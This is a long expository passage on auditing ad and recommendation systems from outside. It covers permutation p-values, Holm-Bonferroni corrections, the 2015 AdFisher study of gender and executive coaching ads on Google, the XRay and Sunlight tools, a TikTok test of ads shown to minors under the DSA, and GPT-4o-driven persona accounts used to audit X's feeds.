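p = 1 − 0.005^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0000053

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticizes the many software packages that would report zero here. Its greatest concern is what happens when researchers go on to correct such a value for multiple tests. The usual corrections multiply the p-value, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A common remedy is to count the real assignment as one of the draws. If b of w random reshuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

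(b + 1) / (w + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this is exact if the draws are all different and exclude the real assignment. With so many possible assignments, a million draws will practically always meet that condition. For zero out of a million, the formula gives about 0.000001, so AdFisher's figure is conservative, at about five times that value.

This p-value depends more on how many reshuffles the computer tried than on how strong the evidence was. Seven of the 21 AdFisher experiments have exactly the same p-value, although their classifiers' accuracy ranged from 65 to 98 percent. With ten million reshuffles, some of the seven would have had much smaller p-values.

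The p-value is smaller than 65 percent accuracy alone would suggest because the permutation test takes account of which profiles the classifier got right. Someone tossing a coin for each of 100 profiles would get at least 65 right about twice in 1,000 attempts. But that experiment was one of those on substance abuse, in which only profiles that had visited the websites saw the Watershed ads. The classifier probably did something like picking out just 15 profiles as visitors and getting every one right. It would then miss the other 35 visitors and get only 65 of the 100 profiles right, but random labels would hardly ever make all 15 picks correct.

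### Correcting for several tests

Datta and colleagues ran five gender experiments. If gender had no effect in any of them, each would have had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one would have been 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. A researcher who runs five tests and reports only the one with the strongest result therefore needs a significance threshold stricter than 5 percent.

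The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. AdFisher uses a refinement, the Holm-Bonferroni method, which is never less sensitive and gives the same protection. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. That test and all those after it count as not significant. For the five gender experiments, the calculation goes as follows:

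| Sites visited before collecting ads | Ads collected from | Accuracy | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job sites | Times of India, May | 93% | 0.0000053 | 5 | 0.0000265 |
| Job sites | Guardian, July | 57% | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Job sites and ten popular sites | Times of India, July | 56% | 0.14 | – | – |
| Job sites | Times of India, July | 55% | 0.20 | – | – |
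| None | Times of India, May | 48% | 0.77 | – | – |

The first result is still far below 0.05, but the second is above it, so the procedure stops there. The plain Bonferroni correction would have led to the same conclusions.

The choice of correction method mattered in a group of eight experiments that tested whether visiting websites on sensitive subjects changed the ads. One of them, which collected ads from the Guardian after visits to substance-abuse sites, had a p-value of 0.0075. This was the fifth smallest of the eight, so the Holm-Bonferroni method multiplied it by 4, giving 0.03. The Bonferroni correction would have multiplied it by 8, giving 0.06, which is not significant. In another group of five experiments, on whether changing the ad settings had any effect, one test's p-value of 0.041 would have been significant without correction, but the Holm-Bonferroni method raised it to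 0.123.

The researcher also has to decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple testing. Datta and colleagues corrected separately for the experiments on each question. If they had treated all 21 experiments as one group, the Guardian result would no longer have been significant. The gender result would easily have stayed significant, since its p-value of 0.0000053 multiplied by 21 is only about 0.0001.

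### Why no outside test can be certain

A small p-value leaves some possibility of error, and better statistics can't remove it. Tschantz and colleagues proved that nobody who studies a system only through its inputs and outputs can be certain whether it uses a piece of information.

For the first half of the proof, suppose a researcher has tested a system and concluded that gender affects the ads. Now suppose a second system ignores its users and shows a fixed sequence of ads that happens to match what the first system showed. The researcher would see the same ads and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

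In the second half of the proof, suppose the researcher concludes that gender has no effect. Another system could show the same ads for every input the researcher tried, and respond to gender only after some input the researcher did not try. This half requires at least two possible values for the sensitive input and at least two possible outputs, which any gender test satisfies. Both halves hold even if the researcher can observe all of the system's inputs and outputs.

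A researcher outside Google can't restart its system and run it again with only the gender changed, as they could with a program on their own computer, and each visit may change how Google treats the next one. So the researcher uses many profiles for each gender and assigns them at random. The imaginary recording could still mislead the researcher, but only if it happened to match a random assignment made after the recording, and the p-value measures how unlikely such a match is.

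To justify using experiments this way, Tschantz and colleagues connected two ideas from different fields. In computer security, a system has "noninterference" when sensitive inputs make no difference to what an ordinary user sees. If two series of inputs, i₁ and i₂, differ only in the sensitive part, the visible outputs must have the same probabilities:

if ordinary(i₁) = ordinary(i₂), then visible(Q(i₁)) = visible(Q(i₂))

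Q(i) is the probability distribution of the system's outputs for the inputs i. In an ad test, the sensitive input is the gender setting and the visible output is the ads.

Under the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition, X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value rather than another changes the probabilities of Y's possible values while other specified factors are held fixed. Tschantz and colleagues proved that information flows from the sensitive input to the visible output exactly when the sensitive input has a causal effect on that output, with the ordinary inputs held fixed. Researchers can therefore use methods for finding causes from medicine and biology, including random assignment and the permutation test, to detect information flow in a system whose internal workings they cannot inspect.

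Google's inputs include advertisers' bids, which a researcher cannot hold fixed. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treat Google and its advertisers as one system. An effect then shows that the gender setting influenced the ads somewhere in that system, possibly through an advertiser's response rather than Google's own choice.

### What a null result leaves open

A test can find no significant difference even when men and women were treated differently. With 100 test profiles, a classifier needs to label about 60 correctly to reach statistical significance, even before any correction for multiple tests. In one experiment, 59 correct guesses gave a p-value of 0.053. If gender affected the ads only enough for the classifier to label 55 percent of profiles correctly, most experiments of this size would miss the effect.

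The test may also miss an effect because it uses the wrong statistic, as in the car experiment that recorded only whether a browser had seen any car ad. Or Google might notice that all the profiles share an IP address and stop personalizing their ads. Tschantz and colleagues point out that proving there is no effect would mean covering every statistic and every series of inputs, and there are infinitely many of those. That would take a theory of how the system works, which outsiders do not have.

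### Why the ratio of ads is not the size of the disparity

Even when the test finds a significant difference, the number of ads shown to the male profiles divided by the number shown to the female ones may differ from the disparity between real men and women. The profiles are not a random sample of Google's users, so the result need not hold for anyone else. Cross-unit effects, such as competition for the same ads, can also change the ratio.

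Statisticians who study such effects divide the total effect of a treatment into two parts, as *Quasi-randomization tests for network interference* (2024) explains. The direct effect is what a unit's own treatment does to it, and the spillover effect is what other units' treatments do to it. In an ad test, setting a profile to female might directly lead the platform to predict fewer clicks on a job ad. There might also be a spillover effect if five male profiles running next to it use up the advertiser's budget. The ratio of ads combines both effects. An ordinary woman competes with millions of other users for ads, but she doesn't have a set of male test profiles running beside her.

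Separating the two parts requires a different test. Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, showed how to test for spillovers in experiments on networks of connected people. A hypothesis such as "other people's treatment has no effect" doesn't specify the effect of a person's own treatment, so the researcher cannot work out what everyone would have done under a different assignment. The paper's method is to analyze an artificial experiment in which the hypothesis does determine the relevant outcomes. One way is to choose some people to study, keep their treatments fixed, and reshuffle only everyone else's.

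For ads, a researcher could look only at certain female profiles and compare their ads when their neighbors in the block were mostly male and when they were mostly female. That would show whether the neighbors' gender matters, but not the size of the direct effect, because every profile in the experiment has neighbors, and so does every real user.

### Finding the input behind a particular ad

AdFisher's p-value applies to the ads as a whole. To see which ads made the difference, the researcher looks at those with the largest weights in the classifier. Datta and colleagues found this more informative than listing the most frequent ads or the most one-sided ones. Some generic ads go to everybody in huge numbers, and an ad that appears only once is always completely one-sided. But no test has confirmed the individual weights. In the first substance-abuse experiment, the three ads most typical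 of the profiles that had visited the websites were all for Watershed. The fifth was for rolls of drafting paper and is probably an accident, since only four profiles saw it.

AdFisher also tests one treatment at a time. A person's mailbox contains hundreds of messages, any of which might have led to an ad, and testing each one separately would take far too long. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) instead starts with an ad and looks for the input that explains it. The system creates extra accounts and gives each one a different random selection of, for example, a user's emails. If an ad appears mostly in accounts that contain a certain email, that email is probably the reason for it.

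XRay can calculate how well each explanation fits. It starts by assuming that an account with the right email sees the ad with a probability of 0.7, that an account without it does so with a probability of 0.01, and that an ad unrelated to any email appears in each account with a probability of 0.1. It then adjusts these figures to the data. Suppose that accounts 1, 2 and 3 contain an email about a cruise and account 4 does not, and that a travel ad appears in accounts 1 and 2 only. With the starting figures, the probability of this pattern is:

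- if the cruise email triggers the ad: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.146
- if no email does: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.008

The cruise email explains the pattern about 18 times as well.

XRay needs few accounts because each one tests many emails at once. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of accounts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of emails, so going from 100 emails to 10,000 only doubles it. In tests on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube, 80 to 90 percent of the links XRay reported were correct, and it found a similar share of the real links. It misses more links when several emails attract the same ads. If half the mailbox is about the Caribbean, travel ads will appear in accounts that have no single email in common. On Amazon, such overlaps reduced the share of real links it found from 97 to 30 percent, until the researchers put similar items in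 the same accounts.

XRay gives no p-value for an individual finding, so an investigator cannot tell which of its links to trust. Its successor, *Sunlight*, by Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, adds one. Like AdFisher, Sunlight looks for patterns in one part of the data and tests them in another, but it produces a separate p-value for each ad. In the Gmail study, the researchers put each of more than 300 emails into each of 119 accounts with a probability of 0.2. If an ad appears in ten of the test accounts and all ten contain a certain email, the p-value is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the ad appears in only three test accounts, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.2^3 = 0.008.

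A p-value of 0.008 would be good enough for a single test, but Sunlight runs thousands, and correcting for that many leaves far fewer significant results. In a large study of web ads, 75 percent of the possible links had p-values below 0.05 before correction. The Holm-Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent, left 21 percent. Sunlight's default, the milder Benjamini-Yekutieli method, left 46 percent. It allows some false findings as long as they are expected to make up no more than 5 percent of all findings. That may suit an investigator looking for leads, but a single accusation of discrimination needs the stricter Holm-Bonferroni method.

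Every link that Sunlight reported was correct on data from Amazon and YouTube, where the companies tell users why they see a recommendation. But it found only about half of the real links, fewer than XRay. Sunlight also assumes that the profiles do not affect each other, which Datta, Tschantz and their colleagues were unwilling to do. Lecuyer and colleagues accept the assumption in return for results that are easier to interpret, and recommend a follow-up investigation in every case. Sunlight does avoid the worst error of the chi-squared test in the car experiment, because it counts the accounts that saw an ad rather than the number of times the ad appeared.

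Both systems can detect targeting based on simple combinations of inputs, such as showing an ad when an account contains either of two emails. More complicated rules are harder to detect. *Web Transparency for Complex Targeting* presents a method whose answers become exact as the amount of data grows, and identifies the kinds of targeting rules that nobody could distinguish from noise.

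## The 2015 study of gender and job ads on Google

Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments with AdFisher, one of which produced the finding about executive coaching ads. The result is very strong by the field's statistical standards, but it came from a single run in May 2014, and none of the study's other gender tests reached significance.

### The result from May 2014

AdFisher ran 1,000 profiles in 100 blocks, with half the profiles set to female and half to male. The profiles visited the top 100 employment sites and then collected 43,393 ads from the Times of India, 736 of them distinct. The classifier identified the gender setting of 93 percent of the test profiles from their ads, with a p-value below 0.00005 after correction for the other gender tests.

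The two ads that pointed most strongly to a male profile came from careerchange.com, the website of the Barrett Group, a career coaching service. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male profiles and 318 times to the female ones. One ad, "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only", accounted for nearly all of those showings. The table gives the figures for both ads and for four others that the classifier weighted heavily.

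| Ad | Male profiles reached (of 500) | Female profiles reached (of 500) | Times shown to men | Times shown to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200k+ Jobs - Execs Only | 402 | 60 | 1,816 | 311 |
| Find Next $200k+ Job | 11 | 2 | 36 | 7 |
| Become a Youth Counselor | 45 | 0 | 310 | 0 |
| Goodwill - Hiring | 15 | 45 | 39 | 121 |
| Jobs (Hiring Now) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 45 |
| 4Runner Parts Service | 2 | 6 | 5 | 36 |

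The main coaching ad reached 402 of the male profiles (80 percent) and 60 of the female ones (12 percent). The female profiles that received it saw it about five times each, slightly more often than the male profiles that received it. The gap in total showings therefore came almost entirely from which profiles received the ad, rather than how often each one saw it. The researchers' project page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, gives both the profile counts and the number of showings. The profile counts are better to quote because the profile is the unit of the experiment.

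This ad alone is enough to guess the gender of about 842 of the 1,000 profiles correctly, by labeling every profile that saw it "male" and every other profile "female". The classifier was more accurate than that on its 100 test profiles, so it probably used other ads as well, unless the coaching ad happened to separate those 100 by gender better than it did the rest.

The other rows fit the usual story less well. *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*, a Carnegie Mellon news release (Spice, 2015), contrasts the coaching ads with the ads most associated with female profiles, which were for a generic job-posting service and an auto dealer. But each of those reached only six of the 500 female profiles, and two or three male ones. A hiring ad for Goodwill, a charity that runs thrift stores, is a better example, because it reached 45 female profiles and 15 male ones. The most one-sided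 ad, which reached 45 male profiles and no female ones, was for training as a youth counselor, which is not an executive job.

The researchers had not set out to test ads for high-paid work. One of them, Anupam Datta, told Spice that the finding "just came out of the blue". The permutation test confirmed that the gender setting changed the ads, but the researchers described the change as being about high-paid jobs only afterwards, when they read the ads with the largest weights. Describing a result after seeing the data usually calls for caution, but a split of 402 to 60 is far too large to be luck.

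### The four inconclusive tests

In the other gender test from May, the profiles set a gender and then went to the Times of India without visiting any job sites. They collected 40,400 ads, and the classifier did no better than guessing (48 percent accuracy, p = 0.77). Perhaps the coaching ad only went to users who seemed to be looking for work. But Datta and colleagues did not randomly divide profiles between the two May tests, so the difference may also be due to when each one ran.

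The most important of the four is the July repeat, which used the same setup as the successful test. It produced 35,032 ads, an accuracy of 55 percent and a p-value of 0.20. One of the two coaching ads was gone, and their combined showings had fallen from 2,170 to 48. All 48 went to male profiles.

A third test used the Guardian's website to see whether the effect was specific to one newspaper. That page showed three ads per load instead of five, and the profiles collected 22,596 ads in 53 hours. The classifier's accuracy was 57 percent (p = 0.12). In the remaining test, also in July, the profiles visited the ten most popular US websites as well as the job sites, which gave them a somewhat fuller browsing history. They then collected 28,738 ads from the Times of India, and the classifier's accuracy was 56 percent (p = 0.14).

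All three July classifiers did slightly better than guessing, which could reflect a weak effect or chance. None of these tests shows that Google treated male and female profiles alike.

Datta and colleagues attribute the failed repeat to the drop in the number of coaching ads, and suggest that a longer experiment might have succeeded. The July data support the first claim. The ad reached only 15 of the 500 male profiles, so on average one or two of the 50 male profiles in the test data would have seen it. Even a classifier that had learned the right pattern would have gained about one correct guess from the ad. The classifier did rank the ad as its second most useful sign of a male profile.

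Testing a narrower question would have required much less data. The coaching ad had already stood out in the May run, so a researcher could have tested only whether it again went to more men than women. That test could have used all 1,000 July profiles. Fifteen of them received the ad, and all fifteen were male. If gender had made no difference, the probability of random assignment producing that split would have been at most 1 in 2^15, or about 1 in 33,000.

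A test that someone thinks of after seeing the ads is weaker than one planned in advance. Still, the figure suggests that the campaign had shrunk but the pattern was still there in July. An ad for truck-driving jobs had the same split in July, 15 men and no women, but it is much weaker evidence because nobody had predicted it and it was one of 954 different ads.

Other July ads also showed possible gender differences. "Business Loans for Women" appeared 70 times to female profiles and once to a male one, and an ad for nursing degrees appeared 31 times to female profiles and 10 times to male ones. But only 13 female profiles saw the loan ad and 11 saw the nursing ad, too few for either ad to help the classifier much in telling the genders apart.

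Some of the study's other results were more consistent when repeated. All four experiments with websites about substance abuse found a significant difference, in both May and July and on both newspapers' sites, with accuracies from 62 to 98 percent. Ads for the Watershed rehabilitation center were the strongest sign of a treated profile in all four. Results from the experiments on Google's settings page were mixed. Opting out of tracking changed the ads in the only experiment that tested it. Removing an interest in dating changed the ads in May (74 percent accuracy) but not detectably in July, although a separate July test that counted dating ads did find a drop. Removing an interest in weight loss also changed the ads in May but not detectably in July. When the researchers counted ads containing the word "fitness", the profiles that had removed the interest saw slightly more of them, 21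 against 16, a difference well within chance.

The substance-abuse result depended on one advertiser as much as the gender result did. It was replicated because Watershed was still advertising heavily in July, when the Guardian's site showed one of Watershed's ads 1,847 times to profiles that had visited the substance-abuse sites. If Watershed had stopped advertising in June, this result might also have failed to replicate.

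### What a result from one campaign supports

The May experiment used 1,000 profiles to test whether the gender setting changed the ads that week, and its evidence on that question is about as strong as an outside test can provide. But many people take the study as evidence about whether Google tends to show high-paid opportunities to men. For that broader question, the natural unit of analysis is the advertising campaign, and the study has only one. Running a million profiles in May 2014 would have lowered the p-value without adding a second campaign.

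Answering the broader question would require following many job-related campaigns over many months and counting how many favored each gender. The ads from this study are a small, unsystematic sample. Ads for executive coaching, truck driving and youth counseling went more to male profiles, and ads for Goodwill jobs and nursing degrees went more to female ones. Some of these differences resemble the familiar division of men's and women's work, but others don't, and most of the numbers are tiny.

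In May 2014, Google's advertising system and the advertisers who used it together produced a gender gap of about six to one in who was offered help toward an executive job, and nothing in the system prevented it. This one campaign is enough to show that such a gap can occur. It also gives Google or a regulator good reason to examine the campaign's records, whether or not other campaigns had similar gaps. The researchers offered the finding as a starting point for such an investigation.

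The May gap matters even though hardly anybody saw the ad in July, because ad campaigns and job searches are both temporary. The change in July would not have helped a woman who was looking for an executive post in May. Similarly, a test that finds no discrimination in July is little evidence about May, so outsiders who want to monitor ads have to keep testing. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Google later made similar experiments harder to run when it stopped letting users see or edit their demographics and inferred interests without signing in.

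### Mistakes in retellings of the study

Accounts of the study often greatly overstate the size of the gender test. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, writes that AdFisher created over 17,370 fake job-seeking profiles and that Google showed them 600,000 ads. Those are the totals for all 21 experiments, including those on rehabilitation, disability, dating and weight loss. MarTech's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds Gender Discrimination In Ads Shown On Google* gives the correct number of profiles for the gender test, 1,000, but attributes all 600,000 ads to them.

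| | Profiles | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| The gender test with the significant result | 1,000 | 43,393 |
| All five gender tests | 5,000 | 170,159 |
| All 21 experiments | 17,370 | more than 600,000 |

Treating all 17,370 profiles as part of one gender test exaggerates the sample size and hides the four inconclusive tests. One test of 1,000 profiles showed a clear difference, while the other four, with 4,000 profiles in total, showed no significant difference.

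Another common mistake is to describe the ads as job openings. The main ad was for the Barrett Group, which sold coaching to people who wanted high-paying jobs. The headline of Mic's *Google's Sexist Career Ads Recommend Higher-Paying Jobs to Men* suggests that Google was showing openings, and the phrase "$200k+ Jobs" in the ad's title could give the same impression. The researchers made their own wording more precise between versions. A draft described an ad "encouraging the taking of high paying jobs", while the conclusion of the published paper refers to ads for coaching services.

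### Whether to call it discrimination

In the same draft, Datta and colleagues called the finding "suggestive of discrimination" and did not try to settle when discrimination is acceptable. In the published paper, however, they write that they are comfortable with the word "discrimination" both in its descriptive sense, which the experiment supports directly, and in its moral sense, which they present as their personal view.

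Their moral case rests mainly on the outcome, a possible widening of the pay gap, rather than on how the system selected the ads. They accept that nobody may be at fault. They argue that gender discrimination is so widespread in society that blaming one company may overlook the conditions that make such results hard to avoid. On this view, an outcome can be unjust even if no person or company acted unjustly. Readers who think discrimination requires someone who discriminates will find the word too strong, and more data from the experiment would not change their minds.

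Datta and colleagues add that they know of no justification for showing these particular ads more to men. This is a weak argument on its own, because they could not see why the system chose the ads and so could not know what reasons there might have been. The weakness matters less than it seems, though, because they would object even if the reason made economic sense.

The assumption that seeing the ad is an advantage is easier to challenge. The Barrett Group was advertising a coaching service, and the study did not measure whether the service helped anyone. If the coaching was poor value for money, women who did not see the ad were spared an expense. The argument about the pay gap holds only if the coaching was useful, or at least if the ad itself encourages people to aim higher.

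The researchers could call the result discrimination without claiming that anyone had broken a rule. Google's policies allowed it to show different ads to men and women. In their later paper with legal scholars, Datta and colleagues note that Google barred advertisers from using "sensitive information" about users to create interest-based ads, and that this category covered race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion but not gender. The researchers also could not determine from the experiment who had caused the difference, so they had no particular party to accuse.

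Some people object that the study found only ordinary marketing. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes a news story on the study with the heading "Discrimination is inherent to advertising". Datta and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the point of profiling is to treat some people differently. The Markup's *Google has been allowing advertisers to exclude nonbinary people from seeing job ads* (2021) describes targeting by gender or age as perfectly legal and very common for most products. Showing razors to men and lipstick to women is not unusual, but a profile test would flag that difference as readily as the one in the coaching ads.

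The objection is much weaker for jobs, housing and credit, where US law gives ads special protection. The Markup reports that Google eventually banned advertisers in those three areas from excluding either men or women, after discussions with the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The ban restricts what advertisers may choose, but it would not by itself prevent a gap that arose in delivery after an advertiser had asked to reach both men and women.

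The coaching ads fall between ordinary product advertising and job advertising. As a business looking for customers, like a gym or a language school, the Barrett Group had every reason to advertise where it expected to find them. But it sold help in getting a well-paid job, and if that help worked, people who never saw the ad lost some of the same opportunity that the protections for job ads are meant to secure.

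## Running profile tests on social media and with AI agents

Researchers can't repeat Datta and colleagues' 2015 gender test exactly, because Google no longer lets people edit their gender without signing in. Signed-in users still had a gender label in late 2022, so a new test could use Google accounts, but it would need about 1,000 of them to match the original. Researchers could instead signal gender by browsing, which is slower, but without signing in they could no longer open the settings page to check which gender Google had inferred.

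Needing accounts is normal on social media, where much advertising now appears, and it is only one of the complications there.

### What changes inside a logged-in app

An account needs a name, a birth date and usually a working email address. The platform can refuse to create it, ask for more proof, or suspend it during the experiment. Each profile therefore takes far more effort to set up than a fresh copy of Firefox, and tests often use fewer of them.

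The ads are also harder to identify. On the Times of India's website, Google's text ads sat in their own boxes. On TikTok, some videos in the main "For You" feed are ads that TikTok sold. In others, a brand has paid the creator or is promoting itself on its own account. TikTok earns nothing directly from this second group, and its ordinary recommendation system decides who sees them. A researcher has to decide which videos count as ads, and may be measuring two delivery systems at once.

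The third complication is that a feed responds to what its user does. AdFisher's profiles only reloaded a page and never clicked. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping a video, move a TikTok feed toward a chosen topic and mood. The program scores each new video on both and treats a closer match as a reward. It got TikTok to serve twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control experiment. So if male and female test accounts like different videos, a difference in their ads may come from the likes rather than the gender.

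### A test of ads shown to minors on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bars platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. But the act counts content as an ad only if someone pays the platform to promote it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok obeyed the ban and what happened to commercial videos that the ban doesn't cover.

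In December 2025, the researchers ran four pairs of accounts. Each pair matched a minor aged 16 or 17 with an adult aged 20 or 21 who had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). They kept the age gap small so that a difference would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes. The birth date entered at registration was the only sign of age. All the accounts used TikTok's desktop website from German internet connections, so that EU law applied.

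On its first day, each account simulated an interest in a topic. It searched for terms such as "skincare", and GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, classified each video as on or off topic based on its text. The account watched the on-topic videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, until it had watched 25 of them or gone through 51 videos in total. For the next ten days, it scrolled the For You feed for an hour a day, at the same time as its partner, treating on-topic videos the same way and skipping the rest. The researchers recorded every video, including the skipped ones.

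A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which can interpret images, then examined three frames from each video and sorted the ads into three types:

- formal ads, which carry TikTok's own "Sponsored" or "Ad" label
- disclosed ads, which the creator has labeled "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content"
- undisclosed ads, which have neither label but show signs of selling, such as prices, discount codes, endorsements or a hashtag like #ad

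Two of the researchers independently labeled 113 videos by hand. The model's choice of type agreed with one of them 90 percent of the time and with the other 88 percent. But neither the model nor the researchers could tell whether anyone had been paid. Someone who names products in a makeup tutorial may have bought them in a shop. Undisclosed advertising certainly exists on TikTok. In a preliminary review of about 50 videos, the team found influencers, some with hundreds of thousands of followers, who mentioned a brand deal only in a hashtag or promo code. It is less certain how many of the videos in the "undisclosed" category were paid for.

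The researchers dropped politics from the analysis because both political accounts had drifted into narrow feeds full of AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistan, which neither the model nor the human checkers could label reliably. The six remaining accounts received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 (19 percent) were ads of some type. In this table, "creator ads" includes both disclosed and undisclosed ones.

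| Account | Videos | Formal ads | Formal ads matching interest | Creator ads | Creator ads matching interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 651 | 21 | 1 | 148 | 136 (92%) |
| Beauty, age 21 | 1,088 | 6 | 2 | 240 | 154 (64%) |
| Fitness, age 17 | 876 | 0 | – | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Fitness, age 20 | 2,341 | 301 | 58 (19%) | 233 | 214 (92%) |
| Gaming, age 16 | 868 | 7 | 3 | 44 | 41 (93%) |
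| Gaming, age 21 | 1,271 | 208 | 49 (24%) | 93 | 82 (88%) |

The two adults interested in fitness and gaming received 509 formal ads, and the two minors with those interests received seven. But among the beauty accounts, the minor received 21 and the adult received six.

Solarova and colleagues measured profiling by taking the share of an account's ads that matched its interest and subtracting the share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. For the 16-year-old interested in beauty, 91.9 percent of creator ads were about beauty, compared with 5.6 percent for the other two minors, a difference of 86 percentage points. The difference was 84 points for the minor interested in fitness and 93 for the one interested in gaming. For the adults' formal ads, which TikTok may legally target, the differences were only 10 to 16 points. The researchers conclude that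 TikTok obeys the ban, but that minors still receive closely targeted commercial videos that the ban does not cover.

Only 14 of the 237 creator ads shown to minors were labeled as ads. The study describes profiling as strongest among the undisclosed ads, but its counts show almost no difference. The ads matched the account's interest in 13 of the 14 disclosed cases (93 percent) and 204 of the 223 undisclosed ones (91 percent). Most creator ads shown to adults also matched their interests, so the targeting was not unique to minors.

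More importantly, the creator ads may not have been targeted any more closely than everything else in the feed. Each account had spent eleven days liking and bookmarking videos on its topic. If 90 percent of the ordinary videos in the beauty feed were also about beauty, the ads among them were just beauty videos that sold something. The study does not report the actual share. This omission hardly weakens the legal argument, because a teenager still gets commercial messages chosen from a profile of their interests. But it does weaken the study's "5-8 times" comparison between minors' creator ads and adults' formal ads, because different systems deliver the two kinds of ad. A recommendation system can fill a feed with whatever the user likes, while a formal ad appears only if an advertiser has paid to reach that user.

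The evidence that TikTok obeyed the ban is thin. The three minors received 28 formal ads, 21 of them on one account. Three of the gaming minor's seven formal ads were about gaming, compared with two of the other minors' 21. The study marks this difference as statistically significant in a table, but its text calls the numbers too small for reliable inference. That caution is justified, because Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. TikTok could also have profiled the minors by a trait other than the topics the researchers tracked.

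The researchers calculated their p-values by treating each ad as a separate unit, which is the weakness Tschantz and colleagues found in the chi-squared test. They assigned interests to pairs of accounts, and three pairs can take three interests in only six ways, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/6. Most people would believe without a p-value that a TikTok feed follows its user's likes, but the comparison between ages is more fragile. Each of the three pairs had one minor and one adult, so there are eight ways to assign the ages. Even if all three pairs had agreed, which they did not, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/8.

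Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that they covered few topics, one country and ten days, because such accounts need powerful computers and constant human supervision. They also acknowledge that real teenagers have several interests at once, that TikTok may treat long-established accounts differently, and that automatic labels contain errors. They still expect the findings to hold for other topics and places. That seems likely for the creator ads, because the effect was large on every account, but three minors in one country are not enough to draw the same conclusion about the formal ads.

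### Language models as test users

An account that likes every beauty video and skips everything else imitates a teenager only crudely. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes a more elaborate approach that uses a language model to predict how a particular kind of person would react to each post. The researchers ran it on X, formerly Twitter, from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. They measured which posts X recommended, not which ads it showed.

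They began by creating 14 imaginary users, or personas. They drew each persona's gender, race, education and home city at random in proportions taken from US Census data, and adjusted the ages to reflect who uses the platform. For politics, they used nine types that the Pew Research Center had identified in surveys, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to the "Progressive Left". They chose each persona's type according to how common it is among people of the same age and gender, but did not take race into account. With only 14 personas, some kinds of people were bound to be missing. None was a "Stressed Sideliner", a politically disengaged type that makes up 15 percent of American adults.

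One persona is a conservative man from Nevada in his thirties or forties, white and Hispanic, who finished high school and did not go to college. The researchers planned 80 accounts for him, in four groups of 20. The first group gave X only details that matched the persona. Each of the others changed one detail that X could see: the second group connected from Texas, the third gave birth dates that made the user at least 65, and the fourth had women's names. In all four groups, the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the same description of a man from Nevada and reacted as that man, so the rule that governed the accounts' behavior stayed the same.

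Earlier tests with social media accounts often changed both together. A "conservative" account might declare different details and also follow different people, so nobody could tell which of the two X was responding to. The new design aims to measure

Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is a property of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are two values of the visible detail, such as two ages, and π is the rule for behaving, which is the same in both terms. E means the average over many accounts.

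Each account had eight sessions a day, each lasting about ten minutes. Four were on X's For You feed, where an algorithm picks the posts. The other four were on the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. For each post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 826 accounts that got through registration made 243,259 of these decisions.

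The first analysis compared the two feeds. For example, toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed and about 5.4 percent of the For You feed, a relative increase of 39 percent. In the table, an asterisk marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Type of post | Change in share, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | +14% | +18% | +9% |
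| Right-leaning | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −6%* | −1%* | −17% |
| Toxic | +39% | +80% | −4%* |
| Polarizing | +32% | +37% | +26% |

The second analysis is more relevant to discrimination because it tests whether the displayed age, gender or location changed the feed. Averaged over all personas, they mostly did not. Displaying an older age raised the extra share of toxic posts in the For You feed by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the extra share of polarizing posts by 1.6 points, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for 18 tests. Gender had no detectable effect on any of the outcomes measured.

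When the researchers looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5 percent level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests, which check all the effects on one outcome at once, rejected the hypothesis of no effect for each of the six outcomes. The researchers conclude that the same change can shift the feeds of different kinds of people in opposite directions, so an average over everyone may hide discrimination against some.

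That is plausible, and important if true, but they rightly call this part exploratory. Each effect comes from comparing two groups of about 15 accounts, and joint tests of this kind can give too many positive results with groups this small. The 252 effects also overlap, since a right-leaning post is also a political one. The accounts signaled location only by state, and one persona's old and "new" locations were both in California. Any effect of that change would be a false positive, which makes it a useful check on the other results. A permutation test that reshuffled the conditions within each persona would be a more general check.

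### Do the model's biases cancel out?

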